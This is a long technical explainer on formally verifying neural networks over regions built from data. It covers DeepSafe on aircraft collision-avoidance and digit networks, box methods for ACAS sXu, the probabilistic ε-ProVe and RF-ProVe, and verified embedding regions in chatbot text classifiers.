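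The preprint adds that domain experts confirmed the 18 regions as safe. This is useful evidence about the true label that Reluplex can't provide, but the preprint doesn't describe what the experts looked at. They can't have inspected every input in a region, and agreeing that a label looks sensible for a kind of encounter is much weaker evidence than checking a large sample.

We can't estimate from these results how much of the whole network is safe, because Gopinath and colleagues chose the 40 clusters for their density, expecting the hypothesis of a single true label to hold best in dense clusters. The remaining 7,060 may well do worse. The preprint also omits the radii of the 18 verified regions and the number of examples in each, so we can't calculate their coverage by volume or by frequency.

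Computing time was one reason to stop at 40 clusters. At up to 12 hours each, checking all 7,100 could have taken nearly ten years on one machine. Gopinath and colleagues had already tried to make the queries easier by giving Reluplex lower and upper limits for each input, which let it determine the state of some neurons in advance. At least one query still ran out of time in 12 of the 36 clusters with reported results.

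This limit matters less today. Three tools in the 2026 competition settled each ACAS Xu query within 116 seconds. At that speed, all 28,400 of DeepSafe's queries would take at most 38 days on one machine. This is only a rough estimate because the competition uses different regions, but it suggests that someone could now check every cluster instead of a selected few.

### Which aircraft counterexamples were mistakes

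A counterexample is a real mistake only if the cluster's label is correct for that input. Gopinath and colleagues asked the developers of the ACAS Xu networks how to find counterexamples likely to be real mistakes. The developers suggested looking for counterexamples that have the same relative heading and the same two speeds as nearby, correctly classified inputs, and differ only in the distance and direction to the intruder.

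Gopinath and colleagues followed this advice with two further checks on each of the 6 clusters with counterexamples. Both checks fix the heading and speeds and vary the other two inputs, so each covers a flat slice of the five-dimensional region. One slice, the *centroid plane*, uses the centroid's heading and speeds. The other, the *maximum plane*, uses the cluster's most common combination of heading and speeds.

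The maximum plane usually misses the centre of the ball, so the search has to use a smaller radius to stay inside. If the ball has radius $r$ and the plane is at a distance $d$ from the centroid, Pythagoras' theorem gives the radius of the slice:

$$r'=\sqrt{r^2-d^2}.$$

With $r=5$ and $d=3$, the slice has a radius of 4 in $L_2$ distance, but Reluplex uses $L_1$ distance. In the original query, the changes in all five inputs could add up to at most 5. The fixed inputs on this plane use at least 3 of that, which leaves at most 2 for the intruder's distance and direction. Because the slice allows 4, it can contain inputs that the original query did not cover, although they are still within the $L_2$ ball from the clustering.

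Reluplex found no counterexamples on the slices for 2 of the 6 clusters. For the other 4, it found some on one or both planes. The experts confirmed that these were valid but considered them small-range or border cases, not interesting or crucial enough to worry about. They also described ACAS Xu as fairly robust.

The two clusters without counterexamples on the slices may still contain real mistakes. A cluster can include many combinations of heading and speeds, and the maximum plane tests only the most common one. The centroid's heading and speeds are averages, so the cluster may contain no example with those values. Running the check once for every combination in the data would follow the developers' advice more closely. Each query would also take less computation, since only two inputs vary.

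In some of the confirmed mistakes, the network advised a strong left turn where the label was strong right, or the reverse. In another, it advised a strong right turn where no turn was needed. These mistakes may be less serious than they sound, because the label has to switch between left and right somewhere, and near that point the two turns may be about equally good. The experts described these as border cases, which suggests that some of DeepSafe's regions reach a real boundary, even though DeepSafe reduces the radius of each cluster to avoid this. The number of counterexamples is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a network is.

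### Handwritten digits

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. DeepSafe split the 60,000 MNIST training images into much smaller clusters than the aircraft data. Clusters with more than one image contain about 13 on average. Forty per cent of clusters contain only one image, compared with 2 per cent for the aircraft network. DeepSafe can't check anything around these single images.

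One likely reason is that the distance between two images depends on where the ink is. Moving a thin stroke sideways by two pixels leaves the digit unchanged for a reader, but it can change nearly every pixel in the stroke's old and new positions. Two copies of the same 1 can then be further apart than a 1 and a 7 that share a stroke. K-means groups the 1 with the 7, so DeepSafe has to keep splitting the clusters.

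Gopinath and colleagues checked the 10 densest clusters, or 0.22 per cent of those with more than one image, again allowing 12 hours each. Each cluster had nine queries, one for each wrong digit, and Reluplex found counterexamples for 88 of the 90. In each of the two densest clusters, it found none for the digit that scored lowest at the centroid. The preprint doesn't report whether Reluplex proved that none exist in these two cases or ran out of time.

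The 88 successful searches show that the network gets at least one input wrong in each of the 10 regions, if the regions' labels are right. They don't show how many different wrong labels it gives, because a single image is a counterexample for every wrong digit that outscores the expected one.

Gopinath and colleagues converted the counterexamples to images and checked them by eye. They show three images of a 1 that the network classified as an 8, a 4 and a 3. They say the results are unsurprising, because networks trained on MNIST are known to be easy to fool.

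The shape of the regions may also have contributed. Under $L_1$, a change of a given total size can be spread thinly over the image or concentrated in a few pixels. Suppose each pixel is between 0 and 1, and the images in a cluster of 1s are at an average distance of 20 from the centroid. They might differ from it by small amounts along the edges of the stroke. But the region also includes an image that matches the centroid except for 20 black pixels turned completely white, which is enough to draw a short line. In the right place, that line could turn the 1 into a 7, and the cluster's images provide no evidence that the result is still a 1.

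Checking the counterexamples by eye guards against this, since a person can reject an image that really does look like a 7.

### The test that was missing

Neither experiment measured how often the hypothesis that each region has a single true label is wrong. The simplest way to measure this requires held-out data, but DeepSafe's general procedure leaves none because it clusters the training, validation and test sets together. The preprint is less clear about MNIST, where it mentions only the 60,000 training images and not the 10,000 test images. If Gopinath and colleagues left the test images out of the clustering, they could have used them to test the regions, but the preprint reports no such test.

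To test the regions, we set aside some labelled examples before clustering that the network hasn't been trained on. We build the regions from the rest of the data, find which held-out examples fall inside a region, and compare their labels with the region's label. If 1,500 out of 10,000 held-out examples fall inside a region and 6 of those have a different label, the regions contain 15 per cent of inputs like those in the data, and the regions' labels are wrong for 0.4 per cent of the inputs they contain. The first percentage, when we count only verified regions, is their coverage by frequency.

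This needs no verifier and would take a few minutes even for the aircraft data. It has to use the same region as the query, which for the aircraft network is the smaller $L_1$ ball, because held-out examples elsewhere in the $L_2$ ball give no evidence about the part that Reluplex checked.

The count is more reliable for many regions together than for a single one. If a quarter of the inputs in a region had a different true label, ten held-out examples drawn from that region would all match its label about 6 per cent of the time. Most digit clusters are too small to expect even ten held-out images in each. Combining the regions gives a more precise error rate, but this average can be low even when a few regions have high error rates.

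The regions are also harder to test on the aircraft data because the data lie on a grid. If we set aside some table entries at random, most of their neighbours on the grid remain in the clusters. Counting how many of these entries match their region's label would show whether the regions are right at grid points, but not between grid points, where a proof is most useful. To test there, we would need new answers from the original collision-avoidance logic at points off the grid.

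Gopinath and colleagues list three threats to the validity of their work. First, a region may contain inputs that should have a different label, which would make some counterexamples invalid. Second, the cluster and the network may agree on a wrong label. The held-out count would address both of these threats, though only for the kinds of input that appear in the data. Third, Reluplex supports only piecewise-linear functions such as ReLUs, so the results may not extend to other networks. This third threat is now the least serious, because the preprint's method can use any verifier and current verifiers handle a wider range of networks.

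Their list doesn't include the random starting centres of k-means. The preprint reports one set of clusters for each network. Repeating the clustering several times would show how much the choice of the 40 densest clusters depends on those centres.

### Predicting how quickly a driver will take over

DeepSafe has also been applied to cars that drive themselves part of the time and then hand control back to a person. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)* describes a prototype that uses a neural network to predict how the driver will take over. A separate controller uses the predictions to decide when to alert the driver with lights, sounds or vibrations.

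*Neural network verification for safety-critical applications*, by Grese and Păsăreanu, explains how to verify a network that classifies a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast. It draws on a 2021 conference paper about a takeover predictor, which they wrote with E. Pakdamanian. Păsăreanu also worked on DeepSafe.

The DeepSafe paper uses targeted robustness to show that the network will not label a fast driver as slow after a small change in the input, and presents this as ruling out the worst-case prediction. But the opposite mistake seems more dangerous when a car hands over control. A car that takes a slow driver for a fast one may give the alert too late, while the mistake the paper rules out may make the alert earlier than necessary. The same kind of query can rule out either mistake, so a user has to decide first which one matters.

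Grese and Pasareanu also describe *sensitivity*, the smallest change in a single input value that alters the network's answer. It shows which inputs a prediction depends on most. They suggest measuring increases and decreases separately, because the answer may change with one but not the other. However, a network can tolerate a change to each input alone and still fail when the changes occur together. Suppose the expected label leads the runner-up by $1.5-a-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the changes in two inputs. If only one input rises by 1, the lead is still 0.5, but if both do, the lead falls to −0.5 and the label changes. Sensitivity helps to explain a prediction, but it can't replace a proof that covers simultaneous changes to all the inputs.

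For larger regions, Grese and Pasareanu start from DeepSafe's clusters but find the radius differently. DeepSafe takes the radius from the data and checks whether the network is safe within it. Grese and Pasareanu use a verifier such as Marabou to search for the smallest change from the centroid that changes the network's predicted label, and they calculate a "verified radius" from the result.

One way to find the largest safe radius is to keep halving the interval that contains it. If the verifier finds a counterexample within 0.5 of the centroid, we try 0.25. If it proves 0.25 safe, we try 0.375. Each query halves the interval, so six queries narrow an initial range of 1 to less than 0.02. A query that runs out of time has to count as a failure, which can make the verified radius smaller than the true one.

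The search gives useful results where DeepSafe would only report a counterexample. Take the cluster {0, 1, 2} with label A, which has its centroid at 1 and an average radius of 2/3. If the network switches from A to B at 1.5, DeepSafe's query fails, but the search still finds that the network assigns A to every input less than 0.5 from the centroid. The search also works for a cluster with a single example, where it is an ordinary local robustness check.

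The disadvantage is that the edge of the region now depends on the network. If the network labels every input below 3.5 as A and switches to B there, the verified radius is almost 2.5, and the region extends well past the last known A at 2. If the true label changes at 2.5, the network is wrong for every input between 2.5 and 3.5, all of which are in the "safe region". A network that is wrong over a wider area would get an even larger region. Using the smaller of the verified radius and the cluster's own radius would prevent this. The result would then be the part of the candidate region where the network gives the expected label.

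Grese and Pasareanu expect these regions to be larger than those found by checking individual inputs, because each region is based on several examples. This is plausible, since a centroid will often be further from a boundary than the examples near the edge of its cluster. But once the centroid is fixed, the number of examples doesn't affect the verified radius, and an individual example that is further from the boundary than the centroid will have a larger radius.

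### When the labels come from people

A label for a driver's reaction time is less reliable than a label for an aircraft encounter because it records how quickly one person reacted on one occasion. The same person might react more slowly in the same situation the next time, and two people with identical measurements might react at different speeds. Sorting reaction times into categories can also give nearly identical reactions different labels. If the limit between fast and medium were three seconds, for example, a reaction time of 2.9 seconds would be labeled fast and one of 3.1 seconds medium.

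DeepSafe's rule that every cluster must have only one label works badly when a few labels are unusual. Suppose that drivers in some part of the input space usually react fast, but 5 per cent of their recorded labels are something other than "fast". A group of 10 examples then has a 60 per cent chance of containing only the label "fast", and a group of 50 has a chance of about 8 per cent. DeepSafe would repeatedly split most large groups because of these labels, leaving many examples alone or in tiny clusters. The splits wouldn't mean that the drivers really differed.

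A clustering rule could instead accept a group when, say, 95 per cent of its examples have the same label. The regions would be larger, but a region labelled "fast" would then mean that drivers in it usually react fast, and the hypothesis that every input has exactly one true label would no longer apply. A verifier could still prove that the network always predicts "fast" there, but this would only show that the network gives the most likely answer. A controller would still have to allow for the drivers who react slowly.

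### Using verified regions while the car is driving

Grese and Pasareanu suggest that verified regions could serve as run-time "guards". A safety controller would store the regions in a searchable list and calculate each new input's distance to their centroids. If the input was inside a region, the controller could rely on the network's prediction. Otherwise, it could act more cautiously, for example by alerting the driver earlier.

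This would be fast, because the verifier runs before the car is on the road. The Safe-SCAD prototype's controller also uses the results of *online verification*, which is done while the system is running. Online verification can check inputs that fall outside the stored regions, but it has to finish before the driver needs the alert. A system could first look for a stored region that contains the input, and run the verifier only if there isn't one.

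The benefit of the proof is less clear once the car is driving, because the controller can run the network on the current input and compare the output with the label of a nearby cluster. If they match, the labelled examples already support the output, whether or not a verifier has checked the region. A proof does show in advance that the network's output will match the cluster's label everywhere in the region.

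A proof can also protect against errors in the car's sensors. Suppose a region has a radius of 0.5, the measured input is 0.35 from the centroid, and the sensors may be off by up to 0.1. The correct input is then at most 0.45 from the centroid, which is still inside the region, so the network would have given the same answer without the error. If the measured input were 0.45 from the centroid, the correct input could be outside the region. A guard that allows for sensor errors should therefore accept an input only if its distance from the centroid is at most the radius minus the largest possible error.

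A guard can also make a mistake worse. If a region has the wrong label, the guard will cause the controller to rely on predictions it should reject. Developers can test for this before installing the guard by using held-out data to compare the network's error rate on the inputs the guard accepts with its error rate on the rest. If the two rates are about the same, the guard isn't useful. The share of inputs it accepts also matters. If only 2 per cent of real driving situations fell inside a verified region, the controller would have to be cautious in the other 98 per cent, and drivers might start to ignore the alerts.

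## Boxes of training points in a small-aircraft collision avoidance system

DeepSafe's ball-shaped regions can contain examples whose labels differ from the region's. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020) rule this out by building boxes that contain no training point with a different label. They also tested 45 networks instead of one.

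The networks imitate ACAS sXu, a version of ACAS Xu for small unmanned aircraft. It gives the same five advisories, and its lookup table for horizontal turns holds scores for 121 million encounters. The table takes up about 2 gigabytes, which is too much for some small aircraft. Irfan and colleagues trained 50 networks on an early prototype of the table, dividing the encounters among them as in ACAS Xu. Each network has five inputs and 150 ReLUs. Together the networks need 792 kilobytes and give the same advisory as the table in 94.4 per cent of its encounters. For five of them, the table's advisory is always "clear of conflict", so a constant could replace them. Irfan and colleagues tested the other 45.

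### Growing boxes on a grid

The first step groups neighbouring table points with the same advisory into clusters. A cluster can have any shape, but a verifier needs a region with simple bounds, so the second step divides each cluster into boxes. A greedy algorithm takes the points one at a time and tries to expand an existing box just enough to include each point. It keeps the expanded box if all the table points inside belong to the cluster. If no existing box can take the point, the algorithm starts a new box with it.

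Suppose the advisory is A at (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2), which form an L, and B at every other point. Starting from (0, 0), the algorithm extends the first box along the bottom to (2, 0). It can't add (0, 1), because the larger box would also contain (1, 1), where the advisory is B. So (0, 1) starts a second box, which grows to include (0, 2). If the algorithm had reached (0, 1) before (1, 0), the vertical box would have included (0, 0) instead.

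Each box ends at its outermost training points, so the boxes leave out the space between an A and a neighbouring B, where the advisory changes. Irfan and colleagues intended this gap. But the boxes also leave out the space between (0, 0) and (0, 1), which are both As but are in different boxes. Irfan and colleagues suggest a second pass to add such areas, but they didn't carry it out.

In five dimensions, the boxes can leave out most of the space. A box in the middle of the table with five table values along each side is four steps long in each dimension. If each point represents a region one step wide in each dimension, the five values along a side represent five steps, so the box fills $(4/5)^5$, or 33 per cent, of the space its points represent. A box with only two values along each side fills 3 per cent. Irfan and colleagues don't report what share of the input space their boxes cover.

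Many of the boxes probably have no five-dimensional volume. To have any, a box needs at least two values along each of the five dimensions, which means at least $2^5=32$ points. Irfan and colleagues give more than 810,000 training points per network and an average of 75,801 boxes, or about 11 points per box. With 810,000 points, at least two thirds of the boxes would have to be flat in some dimension, like the two lines that make up the L. The number of points is also puzzling, because the grid they describe has 2.4 million encounters per network. Even 2.4 million points would average only 32 per box, so a few very large boxes would leave many flat ones. Irfan and colleagues could have measured flat boxes by length or area instead, but they don't explain what they did.

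### From a failed box to a robust volume ratio

As in DeepSafe, the verifier checks each wrong advisory separately. When it finds a counterexample, Irfan and colleagues split the box into four by halving its widest sides, and check each piece. They keep splitting the pieces that fail until every side is down to 5 per cent of that input's full range. If $v_H$ is the volume of the original box and $v_A$ is the total volume of the pieces that still fail, the *robust volume ratio* is

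$$\frac{v_H-v_A}{v_H}.$$

In a one-dimensional example, the box runs from 0 to 16, the smallest piece has length 1, and the network is wrong only between 5.2 and 5.3. The whole box fails. Of its four quarters, only the one from 4 to 8 fails, and within that quarter only the piece from 5 to 6. The ratio is therefore 15/16, or 93.75 per cent, although the network is right in more than 99 per cent of the box. The ratio is a lower bound because a failed piece counts as entirely wrong, even if the network is wrong at just one point in it.

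The smallest pieces are fairly coarse. Five per cent of the range is about 1,800 feet of distance to the intruder, or 18 degrees of angle. If the table's 41 angles are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so a box that spans one or two steps is too narrow to split by angle.

The lower bound may be too high, because the verifier can't exactly represent the regions it checks. The table gives the intruder's position as a distance and a direction, while the networks take two straight-line coordinates. In those coordinates, a range of distances and directions has two curved sides. Irfan and colleagues replace each curve with a straight line inside the region. Every counterexample is then valid, but a proof of robustness doesn't cover the slivers between the lines and the curves. The sliver at the far side is at most 0.3 per cent as thick as the distance to the intruder when the region is 9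 degrees wide, but up to 29 per cent when it is 90 degrees wide. The published algorithm subtracts only the pieces that fail, so it seems to count the slivers as robust without checking them.

### What the sample showed

Irfan and colleagues used Marabou to check a sample of 36,375 boxes, about 1 per cent of the total, and found adversarial examples for every network. The median ratio across the 45 networks was 99.66 per cent and the mean was 97.68 per cent. Forty-one networks scored above 95 per cent, three more scored above 80 per cent, and the worst scored 67.03 per cent.

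Checking boxes instead of single training points cut the number of robustness checks roughly tenfold, before any splitting. Marabou finished checking every box in the sample. All but 98 took less than 20 minutes on four threads, with a median of 3 seconds and a mean of 14. At that mean, all 3.4 million boxes would take about 550 days on one machine running four threads, or less than a week on a hundred such machines.

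Because the sample was random, these results are more representative of the networks as a whole than DeepSafe's results from its 40 densest clusters. But the ratio describes only the insides of the boxes, so a score of 99.66 per cent doesn't mean that the verified regions cover 99.66 per cent of the input space. As with DeepSafe, mistakes are most likely in the parts left out.

Some of the failures are also ordinary errors, because the networks disagree with the table at 5.6 per cent of its points, and each of those points belongs to a box. Running the networks on the table would find these errors without a verifier. Irfan and colleagues don't separate them from errors that occur only between table points, which a verifier is needed to find.

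### Why the label is known between the points

In ACAS sXu, the label of a region follows from how the system works, whereas with most data it is only presumed. The system's table covers the full range of encounters, and when a real encounter falls between the table's points, the system uses the nearest one. Every encounter therefore has a correct label, at least in the sense of what the original system would do.

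This makes the label correct throughout each box. Any input in a box lies in a small cell of the grid, and the corners of that cell are also in the box. The table point nearest the input is one of those corners, which all have the same advisory. No such argument supports DeepSafe's average radius, or would support a box drawn around photographs of cars. A blend of two car photographs can show nothing recognisable, and no rule determines what its label should be.

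Comparing a network with the table tests only how well the network imitates it. The table's designers calculated it from a model of how encounters unfold, and a network that copies it perfectly also copies its mistakes.

The nearest-point rule also suggests a way to avoid the verifier. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding each input to a fixed grid before it reaches the network. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, and a computer can run them all. If the ACAS sXu networks rounded their inputs to the table's grid, they would agree with the original system on every input whose nearest table point they get right, and no space between boxes would go unchecked. This is practical for a network with five input variables, but not for one that reads the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit.

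### Wrong advisories that don't cause collisions

One wrong advisory does not necessarily cause a collision, because the network gives a new one every second. Irfan and colleagues therefore also analysed the networks in a *closed loop*, together with a model of how the two aircraft move. They adapted a method from Julian and Kochenderfer's *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). The method divides the possible encounters into cells and uses a verifier to find every advisory the network could give in each cell. It then uses the model to find every cell the aircraft could reach one second later. Repeating these steps produces a set that includes every cell the aircraft could reach, and possibly some they could not. If the set contains no collision, no collision is possible in the model.

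The model fixes the aircraft's speed at 186 feet per second and the intruder's at 142. In the main analysis, the intruder flies straight and the aircraft turns at exactly the advised rate. A grid of 6.9 million cells was too coarse to give an answer. With 34.6 million cells, Irfan and colleagues proved that the aircraft are never less than 500 feet apart horizontally when they lose vertical separation, which is their definition of avoiding a near mid-air collision. They then repeated the analysis with small errors in both aircraft's turn rates:

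| Turn-rate error (degrees per second) | Separation proved for the networks (feet) | Separation proved for the table (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 781 |
| 0.1 | 819 | 410 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 280 |

At 0.2 degrees per second, the method can't prove either system safe. They may still be safe, because the collisions may come from the method's overestimate. But the margin is small compared with the model's other simplifications. For instance, the model uses 3.5 degrees per second for a strong turn, while the description of the advisories gives 3.0. It also assumes that the aircraft flies almost straight after "clear of conflict", although that advisory leaves it free to turn.

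In these results, local robustness is a poor proxy for safety. Every network has adversarial examples, but no collision is reachable in the model. The comparison isn't exact, because the boxes cover all speeds and the closed-loop proof covers only one pair of speeds. Robustness also isn't enough for safety. A network that matched the table everywhere would have a perfect robust volume ratio, but with a turn-rate error of 0.1, the method fails to prove the table safe, although it proves the networks safe.

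The fixed speeds matter, and the ACAS sXu proof should not be taken as evidence about other speeds. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the older ACAS Xu networks over their full range of speeds, assuming that the intruder flies straight and that turns are perfect. They usually found a collision within a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back into danger. When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second and rounded the positions and headings to a grid, they proved that the rounded system avoids every collision.

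### Finding safe boxes without training data

ε-ProVe, which Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, also divides the input space into boxes, but it uses no training data. The user supplies a range for each input and a condition that the output should meet. ε-ProVe starts with one box that covers the whole range, draws random inputs spread evenly over it, and runs the network on them. If they all meet the condition, it accepts the box as safe. If none do, it marks the box as unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the test on each half, down to a minimum size.

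The number of random inputs comes from a 1942 result by the statistician S. S. Wilks on *tolerance limits*. Suppose the network meets the condition in a share $p$ of a box's volume. The chance that $n$ random inputs all meet it is $p^n$. If $p$ is below some required share $R$, this chance is below $R^n$. To keep it under $\delta$, we need

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln R}.$$

For $R=0.995$ and $\delta=0.001$, the formula gives 1,378.1, so 1,379 inputs are enough for one box. Checking more boxes increases the chance that a bad one will pass. For the guarantee to hold for all $m$ boxes at once with confidence $\alpha$, each box needs $n\ge\log_R(1-\alpha^{1/m})$ inputs. For 10,000 boxes and a confidence of 99.9 per cent, that is 3,216 inputs per box. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500. The method's main attraction is that this number doesn't depend on the network's size or input dimension.

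On one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe found 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds. They filled 97.47 per cent of the range, while the true safe share, estimated from a million random inputs, was 99.25 per cent. Across all the networks in the 2023 preprint of *Enumerating Safe Regions*, the boxes fell short of the estimated safe share by an average of 1.27 per cent. Marzari and colleagues also ran an exact method on each of the 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had accepted for a small network with two inputs. Only two boxes contained violations, which filled less than 0.05 per cent of each, below the 0.5 per cent that $R=0.995$ allows.

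Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much of the safe space ε-ProVe finds, but it doesn't explain the good coverage on ACAS Xu, which is an experimental finding. The theorem requires $R>1-\varepsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the minimum box side. For five inputs and $R=0.995$, $\varepsilon$ would have to be more than a third of the range. If the safe space divides into boxes with sides of at least $k\varepsilon$, the guaranteed share is $((k-2)/k)^d$. Since $k\varepsilon$ can't exceed 1, $k$ is at most 2 and the guaranteed share is zero.

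A box that ε-ProVe accepts may still contain adversarial examples, so it is not a verified region. If these examples fill 0.01 per cent of the box, 3,500 random inputs will miss them all about 70 per cent of the time. That may be acceptable if inputs vary at random, but an attacker searches for adversarial examples. ε-ProVe also needs someone to write down the condition, whereas Irfan and colleagues take the right advisory for each box from the table.

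### Fewer boxes and tighter bounds

Repeatedly splitting one large box can leave thousands of fragments. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor, RF-ProVe, which again starts from labelled points, but uses the network to label them. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains many small decision trees to predict which inputs meet the condition. Each tree divides the input space into boxes. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes whose examples all meet the condition, and tests any box with too few examples on new random inputs.

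On a task in which one aircraft has to rejoin another, the network broke the condition in 3.43 per cent of the volume of the boxes when Marzari and colleagues skipped the test on new inputs, and in 0.3 per cent when they included it. RF-ProVe's final 136 boxes covered 90 per cent of the space that meets the condition. On the same task, ε-ProVe produced 4,929 boxes, covered 85 per cent and ran into memory problems. However, RF-ProVe's published formula sets the confidence for each box separately. With a 0.1 per cent risk per box and 1,000 candidates, the chance of accepting at least one bad box could be as high as 63 per cent.

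*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) applies the same statistics to bound propagation. The method uses random inputs to estimate tighter bounds on the values inside the network, and it can resolve some competition queries that ordinary verifiers do not. Its answers hold with a stated confidence instead of certainty.

### A share of volume is not a share of flights

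Both the robust volume ratio and ε-ProVe's safe share weight every part of the input space equally. For ACAS sXu, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second therefore counts as much as one flying at 100, even if small drones rarely meet the faster one. A network could be right in 99 per cent of the volume and still be wrong in half of real encounters, if that half fell in the remaining 1 per cent.

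The share can also change with the choice of coordinates. In coordinates of distance and direction, the ring of positions between 500 and 1,500 feet from the aircraft has the same volume as the ring between 35,500 and 36,500 feet. On a map, the outer ring has 36 times the area. A network that fails only at close range therefore looks much better in map coordinates, even though errors at close range leave the least time to recover.

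In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) weight boxes by probability instead. The user specifies a Gaussian distribution for the inputs, and a bound-propagation method called CROWN proves boxes safe or unsafe. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower limit on the chance that the network meets the condition, and 1 minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper limit.

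For one ACAS Xu network, numbered 3-1, Li and colleagues proved lower and upper limits of 92.3 and 97.2 per cent. Marzari and colleagues ran a million evenly spread inputs on the same network and got 98.15 per cent. If both groups tested the same version of the condition, the difference in how they weighted the inputs was enough to put the second result outside the proven range. A Gaussian is a convenient model of sensor noise, but it may not resemble the encounters a drone actually has. Estimating how often each encounter occurs requires records of real use.

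## Regions around groups of sentences in text classifiers

Every point in an ACAS sXu box represents an encounter that could happen. Text isn't continuous in this way, because no sentence lies halfway between "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?". The text classifiers discussed here receive each sentence as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the words. Sentences with similar meanings should have embeddings that are close together. A verifier can prove that the classifier gives the same label to every point near an embedding, but most of those points don't correspond to any sentence.

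*ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a Python library of the same name that prepares text data for verifiers. Casadio and colleagues argue that the usual check around single inputs gives a sound proof of little practical use, because a region small enough to verify is unlikely to contain any new sentence. The proof therefore gives no more assurance than measuring the classifier's accuracy.

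In a later paper, *NLP verification* (2025), Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues build each region from a sentence and several variants of it. They test the method on two sets of questions that a chatbot should handle with care. The first, R-U-A-Robot, has 6,800 questions. They label 3,400 of these positive, meaning that the chatbot should disclose that it isn't human. The positive questions include 680 ambiguous ones, counted as positive to be safe. The second has 1,417 medical questions, labelled positive, and 1,500 others.

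### From a sentence to a box

The first step generates variants of each positive training question. Simple rules add typing mistakes, such as "Are you a ronot?", or delete, repeat or reorder words. Language models rephrase whole sentences. The variants are supposed to keep the original's label, so Casadio and colleagues leave out some rules where they would change it. For example, they don't add negation to medical questions, because "no pain when straightening knee" may no longer be a request for medical help.

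A language model with 22 million parameters then computes the embeddings. The classifier itself is much smaller. It takes 30 numbers, has 128 hidden neurons and gives two scores. If the original and its variants have embeddings $v_0,\dots,v_b$, the candidate region is the smallest box that contains them all. In coordinate $j$ it runs from

$$\min_i v_{i,j}\quad\text{to}\quad \max_i v_{i,j}.$$

A box with sides parallel to the axes can include a lot of empty space when the points lie along a diagonal. Casadio and colleagues therefore rotate the data so that the directions in which the data vary most line up with the axes. For example, the smallest box around (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3) has an area of 9. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the points fit in a box 4.24 long and 1.41 wide, which has an area of 6.

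They also tried regions more like DeepSafe's, using k-means to divide the positive questions into 50 to 250 clusters and drawing a box around each. If a box contained a negative question, they moved one side just far enough to exclude it, choosing the side that lost the fewest positive questions. This removes the contradictions that DeepSafe can leave in its regions, but only at the recorded examples, so variants of the excluded question may still be inside the box. Casadio and colleagues note that if the classifier labels those variants correctly, the box cannot be verified.

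The next step is to train the classifier on the boxes. Projected gradient descent searches each box for the point that the classifier gets most wrong, and the classifier learns to label that point correctly. The search takes larger steps along the box's longer sides. Finally, a verifier checks whether the classifier gives the positive label to every point in each box.

The proof doesn't cover the language model that computes the embeddings. If an unusual spelling moves a question's embedding out of its box, the proof no longer applies, even if a reader would find the two spellings similar. Some other methods do cover a language model's layers. Casadio and colleagues describe DeepT, by Bonaert and colleagues, which verifies transformers against synonym substitution.

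### Small cubes and data-shaped boxes

Casadio and colleagues compare regions by two measures. *Verifiability* is the share of regions that the verifier proves. *Generalisability* is the share of a target set of sentences whose embeddings fall inside at least one region:

$$\text{generalisability}=\frac{|V\cap(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_l)|}{|V|},$$

where $V$ is the set of target embeddings and $S_1,\dots,S_l$ are the regions. The target sentences are machine-made variants of the positive training questions. If we count only verified regions, generalisability is their coverage by frequency for this artificial collection of sentences.

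The two measures conflict because a larger region contains more sentences but is also more likely to contain a point that the classifier labels wrongly. The table gives results for a classifier without special training. ERAN is an incomplete verifier based on bounds. A dash means no result was reported. The last column counts variants in all the regions, whether or not a verifier proved them.

| Regions (results from Casadio and colleagues) | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | Variants inside |
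|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions: cubes, 0.005 each way | 88.67% | – | 1.95% |
| Robot questions: cubes, 0.05 each way | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions: boxes around word-level variants | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Robot questions: one box for the whole class | 0.00% | – | 50.91% |
| Medical questions: cubes, 0.005 each way | 97.86% | – | 0.09% |
| Medical questions: cubes, 0.05 each way | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
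| Medical questions: boxes around rephrased sentences | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |
| Medical questions: one box for the whole class | 0.00% | – | 37.13% |

For the medical questions, ERAN verified nearly all of the smallest cubes, but together these contained only 10 of 11,209 variants. It verified at most about 4 per cent of the clusters, which group different questions with the same label, as DeepSafe does. The clusters were mostly too large to verify, and boxes around variants of a single question did better.

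Shape matters as well as size, and this is clearest for the robot questions. A cube that extends 0.05 each way has a volume of $0.1^{30}=10^{-30}$, and the word-level boxes have almost the same average volume, $1.28\times10^{-30}$. Yet Marabou verified over six times as many boxes as cubes, and the boxes contained more variants. Unlike a cube, which has the same width in all 30 dimensions, a box can be long in the directions in which rewording moves the embedding and narrow in the others.

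The word-level boxes together fill about $6\times10^{-23}$ per cent of the volume of the smallest box around all the data. The figure of 47.67 per cent overstates how many sentences the proofs cover, because Marabou verified fewer than an eighth of these boxes. If the variants were spread evenly among the boxes, only about 6 per cent of all variants would be in a verified region.

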